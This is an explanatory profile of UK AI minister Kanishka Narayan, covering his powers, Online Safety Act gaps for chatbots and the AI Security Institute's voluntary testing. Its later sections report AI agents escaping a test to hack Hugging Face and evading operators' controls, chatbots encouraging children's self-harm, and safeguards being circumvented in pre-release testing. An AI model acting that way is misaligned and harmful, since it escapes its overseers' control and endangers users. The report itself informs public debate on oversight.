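# Kanishka Narayan as UK Minister for AI and Online Safety, and as AI Minister since July 2026

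## Who is Kanishka Narayan, and what could the minister decide?

Kanishka Narayan is a British Labour politician who has been Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence since 20 July 2026. He has been Member of Parliament for Vale of Glamorgan, in south Wales, since July 2024. From 7 September 2025 until his promotion, he held the more junior post of Minister for AI and Online Safety in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government has since abolished. In both jobs he has worked under more senior ministers, so his public statements on AI are distinct from the government's decisions, some of which other people made.

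The first of those jobs covered the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that requires certain online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Both jobs covered the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In oral evidence published by the UK Parliament, Narayan said that he and the institute both often speak to Ofcom.

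### Career before office

Narayan joined the civil service during the coalition government of the early 2010s and advised ministers in the Cabinet Office and in the business and environment departments. He left in 2016 for the investment bank Lazard, where he spent three years working with governments, large companies and technology start-ups. He then did an MBA at Stanford alongside work for the venture capital firm Atomico, and later led the European operations of Clocktower, an investor in financial technology. During this period he also advised Labour's shadow cabinet as the party's head of technology policy. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI*, a profile published soon after his appointment in September 2025, and Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*, written after his July 2026 promotion, both give this outline.

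He won Vale of Glamorgan in 2024 with a majority of 4,216 and became a minister 14 months later. In between, he served as a parliamentary private secretary, an unpaid aide to ministers, in the environment department. He was already working on technology by March 2025, when he started a constituency campaign, All Hands on Tech, with a pledge of 1,000 new technology jobs in the Vale by 2030.

People in the technology industry welcomed the appointment. Leo Ringer of the investment firm Form Ventures told Transformer that Narayan had understood the brief "from day one", and Ed Bithell of the chip start-up Fractile praised him as warmly. Both work for businesses with an interest in good relations with the minister, and five months later Narayan announced a £100 million UK investment by Fractile. He also had links to people who worry about AI risk. His head of office had been a fellow at Open Philanthropy,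 a large funder of work on AI safety and, as the profile disclosed, the main funder of Transformer.

### What a junior minister can decide

The government's page for the September 2025 post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, gave it six responsibilities:

- AI Opportunities, the government's programme for AI adoption and investment
- the AI Security Institute
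- the Intellectual Property Office
- semiconductors
- Tech for Growth
- online safety

A parliamentary under-secretary holds the lowest of the three main ministerial ranks, below a minister of state and a secretary of state. Liz Kendall was the Secretary of State above Narayan throughout his time at DSIT. Under the *Ministerial Code* (2025), the Prime Minister's rules for ministers, the minister in charge of a department is "solely accountable to Parliament" for its powers. That minister may delegate authority to junior ministers, who supervise the daily administration of "a defined range of subjects". The Secretary of State settles any disagreement between a junior minister and the department's top civil servant.

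Much of the delegated work is routine. *Government ministers*, an explainer from the think tank the Institute for Government, says that junior ministers answer correspondence, take questions in Parliament and steer bills through it, while secretaries of state set objectives and approve the key decisions. Narayan could therefore meet companies, speak for the department in the Commons, bring in regulations and make a case to Kendall. He could not set DSIT's budget or commit the government to a new law. Even Kendall would normally have needed other ministers' agreement to publish a consultation on the long-delayed AI bill, because under the Code most such papers should have that agreement.

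The Code also limits what Narayan's statements in office can reveal about his private opinions. Ministers may argue freely among themselves but must keep to the agreed line in public, and No. 10 clears the content and timing of major speeches and announcements in draft. Cabinet committee decisions are normally announced as decisions of the minister concerned. A press release in which Narayan announces a measure is therefore good evidence that he was responsible for the subject, but does little to show that he chose the measure himself.

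On online safety, for example, Narayan introduced the regulations that made cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm priority offences under the Online Safety Act, and he led a plan on media literacy, according to Dods Political Intelligence. Kendall led on the subject as a whole and championed its most prominent measures, including the ban on social media for under-16s. Narayan had more room to act on AI. Transformer reported in 2025 that Kendall appeared less interested in AI than in other topics, and that Downing Street seemed to have picked Narayan for his technical background. It also questioned how much a junior minister could achieve, noting that his predecessor, Feryal Clark, had made little impression on AI policy.

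### The case for AI growth

Before he took office, Narayan talked mainly about the adoption of AI by ordinary firms and public services, and about which places would benefit. He told Transformer in 2025 that earlier waves of software had raised productivity mainly in places such as London and Silicon Valley, and that the next wave had to be "much more widely shared". He thought this was realistic because AI needs land and energy. He therefore supported AI growth zones, through which the government would turn areas suited to new data centres into regional centres of innovation. The idea came from the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the adviser Matt Clifford wrote for the government. Narayan wanted a zone in his own constituency.

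At the AE Global Summit on Open Problems for AI in late 2024, while still a backbencher, Narayan said that politicians had been changing how they weighed catastrophic, long-term risks against nearer and smaller ones. He said people who cared about both should discuss them in a "yes, and" way and not as "either or". His remarks treated catastrophic risk as a subject for discussion but did not commit anyone to a policy on it. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks, told Transformer that he and Narayan had discussed loss of control over models and misuse by bad actors, and called him "concerned, open-minded".

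A month into the job, Narayan emphasised speed. In *AI Minister Kanishka Narayan*, an October 2025 interview with Zoe Crowther for the political magazine The House, he argued that Silicon Valley might lead on foundational technology such as large language models, but Britain could become "the world's best adoption nation" and move faster than the United States in healthcare and other public services. He blamed Britain's poor productivity on low investment in earlier digital technology and did not want to repeat the mistake. Adoption depended on trust, but polling by the Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos had just found that 39 per cent of UK adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent as an opportunity. Narayan said the whole effort "stands or falls" on whether the government could win the argument as well as deliver.

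Others quoted in the same article had doubts about delivery. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, said that nobody in the public sector had an overview of which AI systems were being piloted or what effect they had. A former Labour adviser thought it was unrealistic for the government to project up to £45 billion a year in public sector savings and productivity gains. When Crowther raised this with him, Narayan did not defend the number and said he was more interested in "the execution".

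By 10 February 2026 he had added a second argument, that Britain must own more technology before it can influence how technology develops. In *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, Narayan (2026) told start-up founders in London that the country had to "get to the front of the bus" before it could steer. To that end he listed a Sovereign AI unit with £500 million to invest in British AI start-ups, more than £1 billion of publicly funded computing power for researchers and young companies, and a £100 million commitment to buy novel chips. He repeatedly used the word "agency", applying it to founders, workers and the state. Later in 2026 a committee chair asked him how Britain could depend less on the United States, which had recently delayed British access to some advanced models. According to a UK Parliament transcript, he began his answer by naming access to critical inputs as one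 of two outcomes that make a country sovereign in AI.

In the February speech, Narayan also said that in his first four months the government had announced about £28 billion of infrastructure in AI growth zones, with 5,000 jobs in the North East, more than 8,000 in Wales and more than 3,000 in Lanarkshire. That July, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign policy think tank, 80 percent of the UK's operating data centre capacity was still in London, and the jobs and investment promised to the North East had not arrived. Industrial electricity cost three times as much as in the United States, a serious handicap for a plan that depends on buildings that use a lot of power. An AI minister has few ways to lower that cost.

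### The reorganisation of July 2026

On 20 July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, dismissed Kendall, broke up DSIT and promoted Narayan. The official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists where DSIT's responsibilities went. AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. Science and innovation moved to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Online safety moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Ian Murray, a minister of state there, became responsible for online harms, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. Narayan has had no formal responsibility for the Online Safety Act since then.

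His new post is shared between BIST and the Cabinet Office. His official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, divides the portfolio as follows.

| Department | Narayan's responsibilities |
|---|---|
| BIST | AI policy, innovation and adoption across the economy; AI growth zones and data infrastructure; Sovereign AI; semiconductors and robotics; AI for science and the AI Research Resource, the state's pool of computing power |
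| Cabinet Office | AI strategy and the taskforce that carries it out; use of AI in the public sector; the AI Security Institute; the AI Economics Institute, shared with the Treasury |

Besides online safety, the Intellectual Property Office has dropped off the list.

Narayan attends Cabinet at the Prime Minister's invitation and is not a full member, although several headlines called him the first "cabinet-level" AI minister. Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, also wrote that the role would sit within Cabinet. Narayan's own description was accurate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, quoted him as saying that Burnham had asked him to attend "as minister for AI". Prime ministers extend such invitations to show what they care about. The Institute for Government gives the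 example of Rishi Sunak, who invited his minister for illegal migration to attend. Attendance also has a practical benefit, since the *Ministerial Code* lets the Prime Minister authorise special advisers, who are political appointees, for ministers who regularly attend.

Four days after the reshuffle, the government announced an AI Taskforce to direct and carry out its AI strategy, modelled on the unit that obtained Britain's Covid vaccines. According to the press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Narayan leads the taskforce. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser who had just stepped down as science minister, chairs it and reports directly to the Prime Minister. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service. It sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet alongside Louise Haigh, the First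 Secretary of State.

### Did the change make the AI minister stronger?

Narayan's supporters point to his access to Cabinet. Clifford, who wrote the 2025 action plan, welcomed his attendance there, and some critics had thought the old brief too wide, as Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty reported. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham told the Commons in September 2026 that giving Narayan the seat had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI within government. Burnham was judging his own decision, but a minister who hears the whole Cabinet's business can object to another department's plans before they are settled, which an under-secretary at DSIT could rarely do.

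Sceptics focus on money and staff. Dods Political Intelligence notes that Narayan works beneath senior ministers in both departments, who control spending and priorities. They are Jonathan Reynolds in BIST and Haigh in the Cabinet Office. Haigh's title usually marks one of a prime minister's closest deputies, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation*. Joint posts have a mixed history. Jo Swinson, who held one in the coalition years, told the Institute for Government that it helped prevent a "silo mentality", while Damian Green, who worked across the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice, remembered "two bosses who may well have two different agendas".

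The most detailed criticism comes from Heloise Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the same institute. Dunlop concedes that DSIT at first struggled for influence across government, but objects that it had got past the disruption of being set up and could at last consider AI together with other emerging technologies, infrastructure and digital government. The AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments, and neither houses the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's online services and includes the government's own AI incubator. She doubts that moving AI to the centre will speed up its use in public services, because the Digital Service struggled to bring about change in departments when it was based in the Cabinet Office. She says such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity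 is counted.

Some of the disruption she predicted followed. More than seven weeks after the break-up, the government had still not settled where a few of DSIT's policy areas and corporate functions would go, as it admitted in a letter to the Commons science committee that MLex summarised in *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). The government also confirmed in the letter that AI policy was split, with overall strategy in the Cabinet Office and growth, innovation and infrastructure in the business department. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, had already warned that the upheaval would take time and resources away from policy in fast-moving fields, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*.

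The two sides are partly measuring different things. Narayan lost no budget in July 2026, because as an under-secretary he had never controlled one, and he gained rank and better access. But technology policy lost a secretary of state who had a department devoted to it and could argue with the Treasury as an equal. Whether the minister's access makes up for that depends largely on Burnham's continued interest. Burnham was still interested on 30 November 2026, when he announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), and he will chair it himself.

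## Which AI chatbots did Narayan say the Online Safety Act covers, and what changed?

While Narayan was responsible for online safety, he told MPs that the Online Safety Act covered chatbots that search the live web and chatbots that let users share content with each other. He was slower to acknowledge that the Act did not cover others, such as a companion app that talks to one person and draws only on its own model. In March 2026 the government proposed a power to bring those services into the Act, and the power became law in April. Ministers do not appear to have used it by early December 2026, and responsibility for it has passed to another department.

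### How the Act sorts chatbots

The Act applies to a service because of what people can do on it, and has no category for chatbots. *AI chatbots and online regulation*, guidance that the regulator Ofcom published on 18 December 2025, explains how this applies to a chatbot or to a larger service that contains one.

| Type of chatbot | Category under the Act | Duties before any change under the 2026 power |
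|---|---|---|
| An assistant that searches the live web to answer questions | Search service | Protect all users from illegal content, and children from harmful content |
| A platform where users share chatbots, or what chatbots produce, with each other | User-to-user service | Protect all users from illegal content, and children from harmful content |
| A companion app in which one person talks only to the bot, which answers from its model alone | None | None, unless it can generate pornography |

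Search and user-to-user services must reduce the risk of illegal activity and act in advance against "priority offences", which include terrorism and child sexual abuse. If children are likely to use a service, its provider must also keep them away from harmful material, such as content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The illegal content duties took effect in March 2025, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026). The rules for a social media post are the same whether a person or an AI system made the image in it.

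Under a separate rule, any service that publishes pornographic images, video or audio, including through a chatbot, must use highly effective age checks to keep children from accessing them. A companion app that can generate explicit pictures therefore has to check ages even if it has no search or sharing function. The rule does not cover anything else the app might tell a user, or chatbots that only write sexual messages.

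The test depends on how a product works, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. A provider could take a chatbot out of the search category by switching off its web search, and the chatbot might still give the same advice about self-harm. The government later conceded in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) that some services escaped regulation because of "certain technicalities" in how they operate. By November 2026 eight in 10 UK children were using AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, and some of them sought companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

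### Narayan's answers in late 2025

Narayan took three questions on chatbots in the Commons on 12 November 2025. Westminster Brief, which republishes Hansard, the official record of debates, carries the exchange. One MP said that chatbots were prompting young people to kill or harm themselves, and asked how the minister could get those chatbots taken down. Narayan replied that the Online Safety Act covered some chatbots, "including live search and user-to-user engagement", and that Kendall had commissioned work on whether the law had gaps.

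Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, was not satisfied. Her committee had heard conflicting evidence from ministers and Ofcom about whether the Act covered generative AI, and the government had refused its call for legislation to put generative AI in the same category as other high-risk services. She asked when the Act covered a chatbot's advice. Narayan said that chatbots involving "live search and user-to-user engagement" were in scope. His wording could suggest that a chatbot needed both features, but either is enough.

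The Liberal Democrat spokesperson then said that one-to-one chatbots fell outside the Act, although they caused some of the most acute harms. Narayan neither confirmed nor disputed this. He agreed to work with Ofcom on classification and said the government would report on the work it had commissioned "at the earliest opportunity".

Narayan was more precise about what the Act covered in his written answers in December. An MP had asked what proportion of chatbots in the UK used search, and whether users had adequate protection from harmful content. Narayan answered on 8 December that the Act regulated generative AI services that either let users share content with one another or search live websites, but he gave no proportion, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. Asked again for the proportion, he replied on 15 December that chatbots which actively search the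 live web would count as search services and that the government was still assessing "the prevalence and nature" of chatbot services, according to Parallel Parliament. The department had still not said how many products fell outside the Act.

Between those two answers, in a debate on AI safety on 10 December, Narayan asked MPs to write to him if they knew of "exceptions or spaces" in the Act's treatment of chatbots that "correlate with risk". Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025) has the speech, in which he also said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. His request was strange because the Liberal Democrat spokesperson had described such a space to him four weeks earlier. He may have wanted evidence that services outside the Act were doing harm, not just a description of its wording. Eight days after the debate, Ofcom listed the features that a chatbot must lack to escape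 regulation, and said that any change to its powers was a matter for government and Parliament.

### The Grok affair and the change of position

In January 2026 there was a public outcry because people were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised versions of other people's photographs. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, both announced investigations into X, the social network that offers Grok. Ofcom could not investigate xAI itself, as the law firm JMW noted in *Non-consensual intimate images*. X is a user-to-user service, so Ofcom could ask what X had done about the pictures people shared there, but Ofcom had much less power over the tool that made them. *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet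 were generally outside the Act unless they were pornographic.

The government said it would ban "nudification" tools, which make clothed people in photographs appear naked. On 2 March it also proposed a wider change to the law on chatbots. Hanson and Levitt (2026), both ministers in the Lords, told the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that work with Ofcom had shown that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI. They were adding the change to the Crime and Policing Bill, a large Home Office bill close to the end of its passage.

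Narayan's answers changed too. In November he had spoken only of what would happen if there were gaps in the Act. On 25 March he wrote that it covered "some AI chatbots" and that the government was "determined to close loopholes" and had tabled an amendment to do so, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In an answer of 5 June, which appears in UK Parliament's *Internet* (2026), DSIT went further and said the government was using its new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the illegal content duties. Over those seven months, Narayan's description of the existing law hardly changed, but the government became more willing to say that the law was inadequate and to change it.

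Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, told the Commons in April that under the change, general-purpose chatbots such as Grok would have to remove non-consensual intimate images proactively or face enforcement by Ofcom. She said the new power would end any ambiguity about whether the illegal content rules applied to them.

### The power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026

MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported that the bill became law on 29 April 2026. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or assist priority offences. The section itself places no duty on any chatbot provider.

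The power covers any "AI service", meaning any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service. Regulations could give these services the illegal content duties that search and user-to-user services already have, and require them to report child sexual abuse material. The regulations could also apply to providers abroad whose services have links with the UK. Ofcom could gain powers to demand information from providers and fine them. Stephenson Harwood puts the maximum penalty for breaching the Online Safety Act at 10% of global revenue. Ministers could exempt some kinds of service from the new duties.

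The range of harms is much narrower, because the power extends only to illegal content and priority offences, and regulations cannot change the Online Safety Act's definition of "harm". If ministers used the power to bring a one-to-one companion app under the Act, the provider would have to deal with illegal content, but it would not have the duty that search chatbots already have to protect children from lawful but harmful content. The app might therefore break no rule if it encouraged a lonely 13-year-old to depend on it emotionally.

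The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, another law passed at the end of April, could fill part of that gap. It lets the Secretary of State require specified internet services to restrict access to the whole service, or to particular features, for children under a chosen age. DSIT's June answer presented the Act as a second way to protect children on AI platforms. This power also has no effect until ministers make regulations.

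The government gave two reasons in its memorandum for taking a power to make regulations instead of writing the duties into the bill. It had not finished consulting, so it did not yet know which measures would work, and waiting for another suitable bill would cause delay. Parliament would have to approve each set of regulations in draft. The Act also requires the Secretary of State to report on progress by 31 December 2026, unless draft regulations come first.

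### Kidron's rival amendments

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, wanted criminal offences in the bill itself. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* gives the text of one amendment, on terrorism and national security. The amendment would have made it a crime to create or supply a chatbot that produced language promoting terrorist offences, or tactics for them. It would also have been a crime to supply a chatbot without assessing it for that risk, or to find the risk and take no steps to reduce it before release. The maximum sentence was five years in prison. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supported the amendments, said that together they would also outlaw coercive design and make senior executives personally liable.

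The Lords passed the amendments on 18 March 2026. Kidron had told them about Sewell Setzer, an American boy whose parents had visited Parliament two weeks before. She said a chatbot on character.ai coerced and bullied him and finally encouraged him to kill himself. She also cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of 10 chatbots would help plan shootings in the United States. A week earlier, 31 organisations and individuals had backed her in a joint statement, according to MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026).

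Kidron objected that the government's version covered only illegal content, and thought it would therefore miss much of what chatbots were doing to children, such as coercing them or making them emotionally dependent. She had little faith in the enforcement system it would add new duties to, and said that system had so far produced a single fine of £55,000. (By October the Commons Library was referring to fines against several platforms.) Parents would still have nowhere to turn, because Ofcom has no duty to resolve individual complaints and the police do not treat a chatbot as a perpetrator.

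She also thought the power gave one minister too much discretion. Officials had told her they had drafted the scope as widely as possible and meant to narrow it later, and they could not guarantee what the final rules would cover. Clement-Jones called it a "Henry VIII power", the usual name for one that lets ministers change an Act of Parliament by regulations. Both Houses must approve the regulations and, as Lord Hanson reminded Kidron, the Lords could reject them, so she overstated the case when she said there would be no oversight. But Parliament cannot normally amend regulations, so members who wanted stronger rules would have to accept what the minister offered or get nothing.

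Jones gave the government's reply in the Commons on 14 April, according to Parallel Parliament. She argued that regulation was more effective and proportionate than criminal law and would apply to companies overseas. She also said Kidron's amendments would not cover image generators that make non-consensual pictures of women, or AI toys such as Gabbo. Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP, answered that companies should have to prevent harm before they release a product. She said nobody designing an aircraft waits for a crash before thinking about safety. Jones agreed that chatbots needed safety by design but said the difficulty was how to require it. She offered the end-of-year progress report instead of the offences Kidron had proposed.

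The government's power covered more kinds of service than Kidron's amendments but fewer kinds of harm. The government had a practical point about foreign companies, since Ofcom can fine them or ask a court to block their services, while a British prosecutor would struggle to bring an executive from California to trial. But this argument about enforcement does not explain why the power had to stop at illegal content.

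Narayan and the minister handling the bill in the Lords met Kidron on the evening of 15 April, the day after the Commons debate. She thanked them in the chamber the next day but was disappointed that they had agreed to meet "only after they had already laid their amendment", according to Parallel Parliament. She said the government was offering "process, not action". Hanson replied that they shared an aim but disagreed about what would work in practice. Another independent peer, Baroness Butler-Sloss, said the government was "very strong on discussion but weak on action", according to Parallel Parliament. Kidron then took her motion to a vote, hoping to send the amendments back to the Commons.

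The final Act contains the government's power and reporting duty instead of Kidron's offences. On 27 April, two days before the bill became law, Kidron recalled in a debate on the schools bill that she had warned the House more children would die if it failed to protect them from chatbots. "We have failed," she said (Parallel Parliament, *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate*, 2026).

### No regulations by December 2026

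The power has been in force since 29 April 2026, but there is no sign that ministers had made regulations under it by early December. Woodhouse's briefing of 8 October and a ministerial statement of 16 November about new codes of practice both still described the Act as applying to user-to-user and search services. The one-to-one companion app was therefore still outside the illegal content duties more than seven months after the government took the power to include it. This supports Kidron's warning about delay more than the government's claim that a power would let it "move quickly".

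Narayan can no longer do much about this himself, because Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, has been responsible for decisions on the Online Safety Act since the July reshuffle. Her minister for online safety, Murray (2026), made the November statement in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*. Nandy set out her priorities in the Commons on 8 September, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). She promised a law requiring phones and other devices to have built-in protections for children, because proposals from Apple and Google to stop children sharing nude images did not go far enough.

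### The under-16 social media ban

More senior ministers were responsible for the ban on social media for under-16s. On the morning of 15 June 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* that Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, would set out the ban that day, along with curbs on AI chatbots and on strangers contacting children in games. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), published the same day, the government had consulted the public from March to May, and nine in 10 parents supported a ban. Narayan was the junior minister for online safety throughout, so he can reasonably claim to have worked on the policy, but Kendall championed it.

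Burnham kept the ban after he replaced Starmer. In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), he and Nandy announced that the regulations would go before Parliament on 8 December 2026 and take effect on 26 May 2027. The ban applies to platforms that both let users see other users' content and have an infinite feed or other features designed to keep people engaged. A chatbot that talks to one child at a time, with no way to share content, does not meet that test either.

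## What did Narayan say the AI Security Institute can and cannot do?

Narayan describes the AI Security Institute as a source of evidence and expertise. It studies dangerous capabilities, tests models that companies agree to share, and helps those companies improve their safeguards. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or to stop a release. Narayan defended this voluntary system in May 2026. After AI agents escaped from several tests that summer, he began to say that testing was not enough and to focus more on defending Britain against attacks and accidents.

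### What the institute does

The AI Security Institute (AISI), now part of the Cabinet Office, has more than 100 technical specialists. It says it tests leading systems before their public release, works with AI companies on safety and security, informs governments and funds research. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. A developer gives AISI early access, its staff look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, and the developer decides what to do about the results.

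Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that these tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and that several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for evaluating models.

In October 2025 a peer asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, not Narayan, answered for the government. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described a body committed to "rigorous, scientific research" and said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

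On 5 March 2026, an MP asked Narayan how adequate the current risk modelling for frontier AI was. He did not say whether it was adequate. According to Parallel Parliament, he replied that AISI worked with the national security community and with companies "to assess and manage the potential risks". He also said it was AISI's job to make the evaluation of risk more rigorous.

### Superintelligence and loss of control

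On 3 December 2025, Narayan answered a parliamentary question about how the government was monitoring and regulating superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" but that the government must take the possibility seriously, according to Parallel Parliament. AISI's role was to build an evidence base, including on whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons and whether autonomous systems could escape control. He promised further steps "where required" but did not name any regulation.

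His answer of 21 January 2026 was nearly identical, although the question was about safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. This time he added that the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid AI progress", according to Parallel Parliament. The repetition suggests both answers came from a standard departmental text, which would make them better evidence of the government's position than of Narayan's own thinking. By 12 October his language was far less cautious. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he spoke of the moment "as we cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence".

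On 5 March 2026, Narayan answered an MP who had asked how the department defined AI loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. He said models could behave "in unintended or unforeseen ways" and that many experts took seriously the possibility of this leading to loss of control, according to Parallel Parliament. He added that AISI was researching the capabilities that might help an AI evade human control, and how prone models were to "misaligned actions", meaning actions that conflict with what people want the models to do.

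In his answer, Narayan named a possible cause of loss of control and two things that AISI measures, but he did not define loss of control or say what would count as an instance of it. He ignored the part of the question about other departments. An agreed definition would have helped in deciding, for example, which incidents a company should report and when the government should step in. Six months later he told Parliament about AI agents that had got around technical controls and acted against their operators' intentions, but he did not say whether he regarded that as loss of control.

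In the same answer, Narayan mentioned the Alignment Project, a funding consortium through which AISI supports outside research. The project will distribute up to £27 million for work on building AI systems that follow human goals without harmful side effects. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI could overstretch its technical staff, and say it should avoid, for example, becoming a research funder.

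### The argument over voluntary testing

Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) records that Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked in the Commons on 20 May 2026 how the government was helping to ensure that AI was developed responsibly. Narayan pointed to "robust regulation at the point of use", AISI and a growing industry of firms that check AI systems. Mohamed then cited warnings that advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear or biological threats. He called AISI's reliance on voluntary commitments insufficient and asked for enforceable international standards.

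Narayan disputed the premise. According to Westminster Brief, he said that regulations already applied to AI at the point of use, that the Crime and Policing Act gave ministers powers over unregulated chatbots, and that the AI Security Institute had put Britain at the international frontier. He said there were also "some voluntary requirements on top of that".

Only the last part of this reply dealt with the risk Mohamed had raised. Laws that apply at the point of use cover a bank or hospital that adopts a model, but do little about a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. The Crime and Policing Act power concerns illegal content and priority offences, and ministers had not used it. Only the voluntary commitments covered dangerous capabilities, and a company can drop those. Narayan did not answer the request for enforceable standards.

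Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP and former minister, then said that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She said that even Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, was calling for compulsory vetting, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that the law had made "a number of those instances illegal", that the government would enforce it robustly, and that there were "ongoing conversations on further policy".

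Grok is an imperfect test of AISI because ministers usually described the institute's work as covering weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous systems, although Lloyd had also included criminal misuse in its research. A model could pass tests for the first three and still undress people in photographs. Dodds's point about power was stronger, since AISI could not have blocked Grok whatever it found. Narayan's answer relied on laws that apply after someone has made an image.

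Narayan's best evidence for the voluntary approach came in the same session, when he called AISI "one of the only labs in the world" to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over its Mythos model.

The Lords discussed that model on 16 June, after the US government had made Anthropic withdraw Mythos and a related model, Fable. One peer said that AISI had found ways around the model's safeguards before launch, including weaknesses that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released it "regardless". The peer asked for a law giving AISI the power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in the UK.

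Narayan sits in the Commons, so another minister answered. According to Westminster Brief, she said that AISI had tested the models and that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on cyber defence, to tell companies and regulators what precautions to take. She thought sector regulators were best placed to manage the risks. She did not dispute the peer's account of the release or say whether AISI should have the power. Earlier she had given the main argument for cooperation, which is that developers respect AISI and "that is why it has early access".

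### Seventeen days without access

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. It wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic then restricted AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer model than the one AISI had tested in the spring, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so the White House's request may not have been the only reason.

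The Trump administration dropped the request after 17 days. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Narayan credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

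Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that AISI could no longer take privileged access for granted. They pointed out that only legislation could give it the power to demand models. Even legislation might not have settled the September dispute, because an American company would have faced a British legal demand and a contrary request from its own government. But a law could have made testing a condition of selling the model in Britain.

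### The summer incidents and the September statement

By then events had exposed another limit of testing, that the tests themselves could cause harm. In July several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan about the incident on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), asking whether companies had to report such incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient.

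Three days later, Narayan made a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). He reported AISI's measurements of how long a cyber task the leading models can be relied on to finish. Since late 2024 that length had been doubling about every five months, a little over a fivefold increase each year. The most recent models had gone well beyond that trend.

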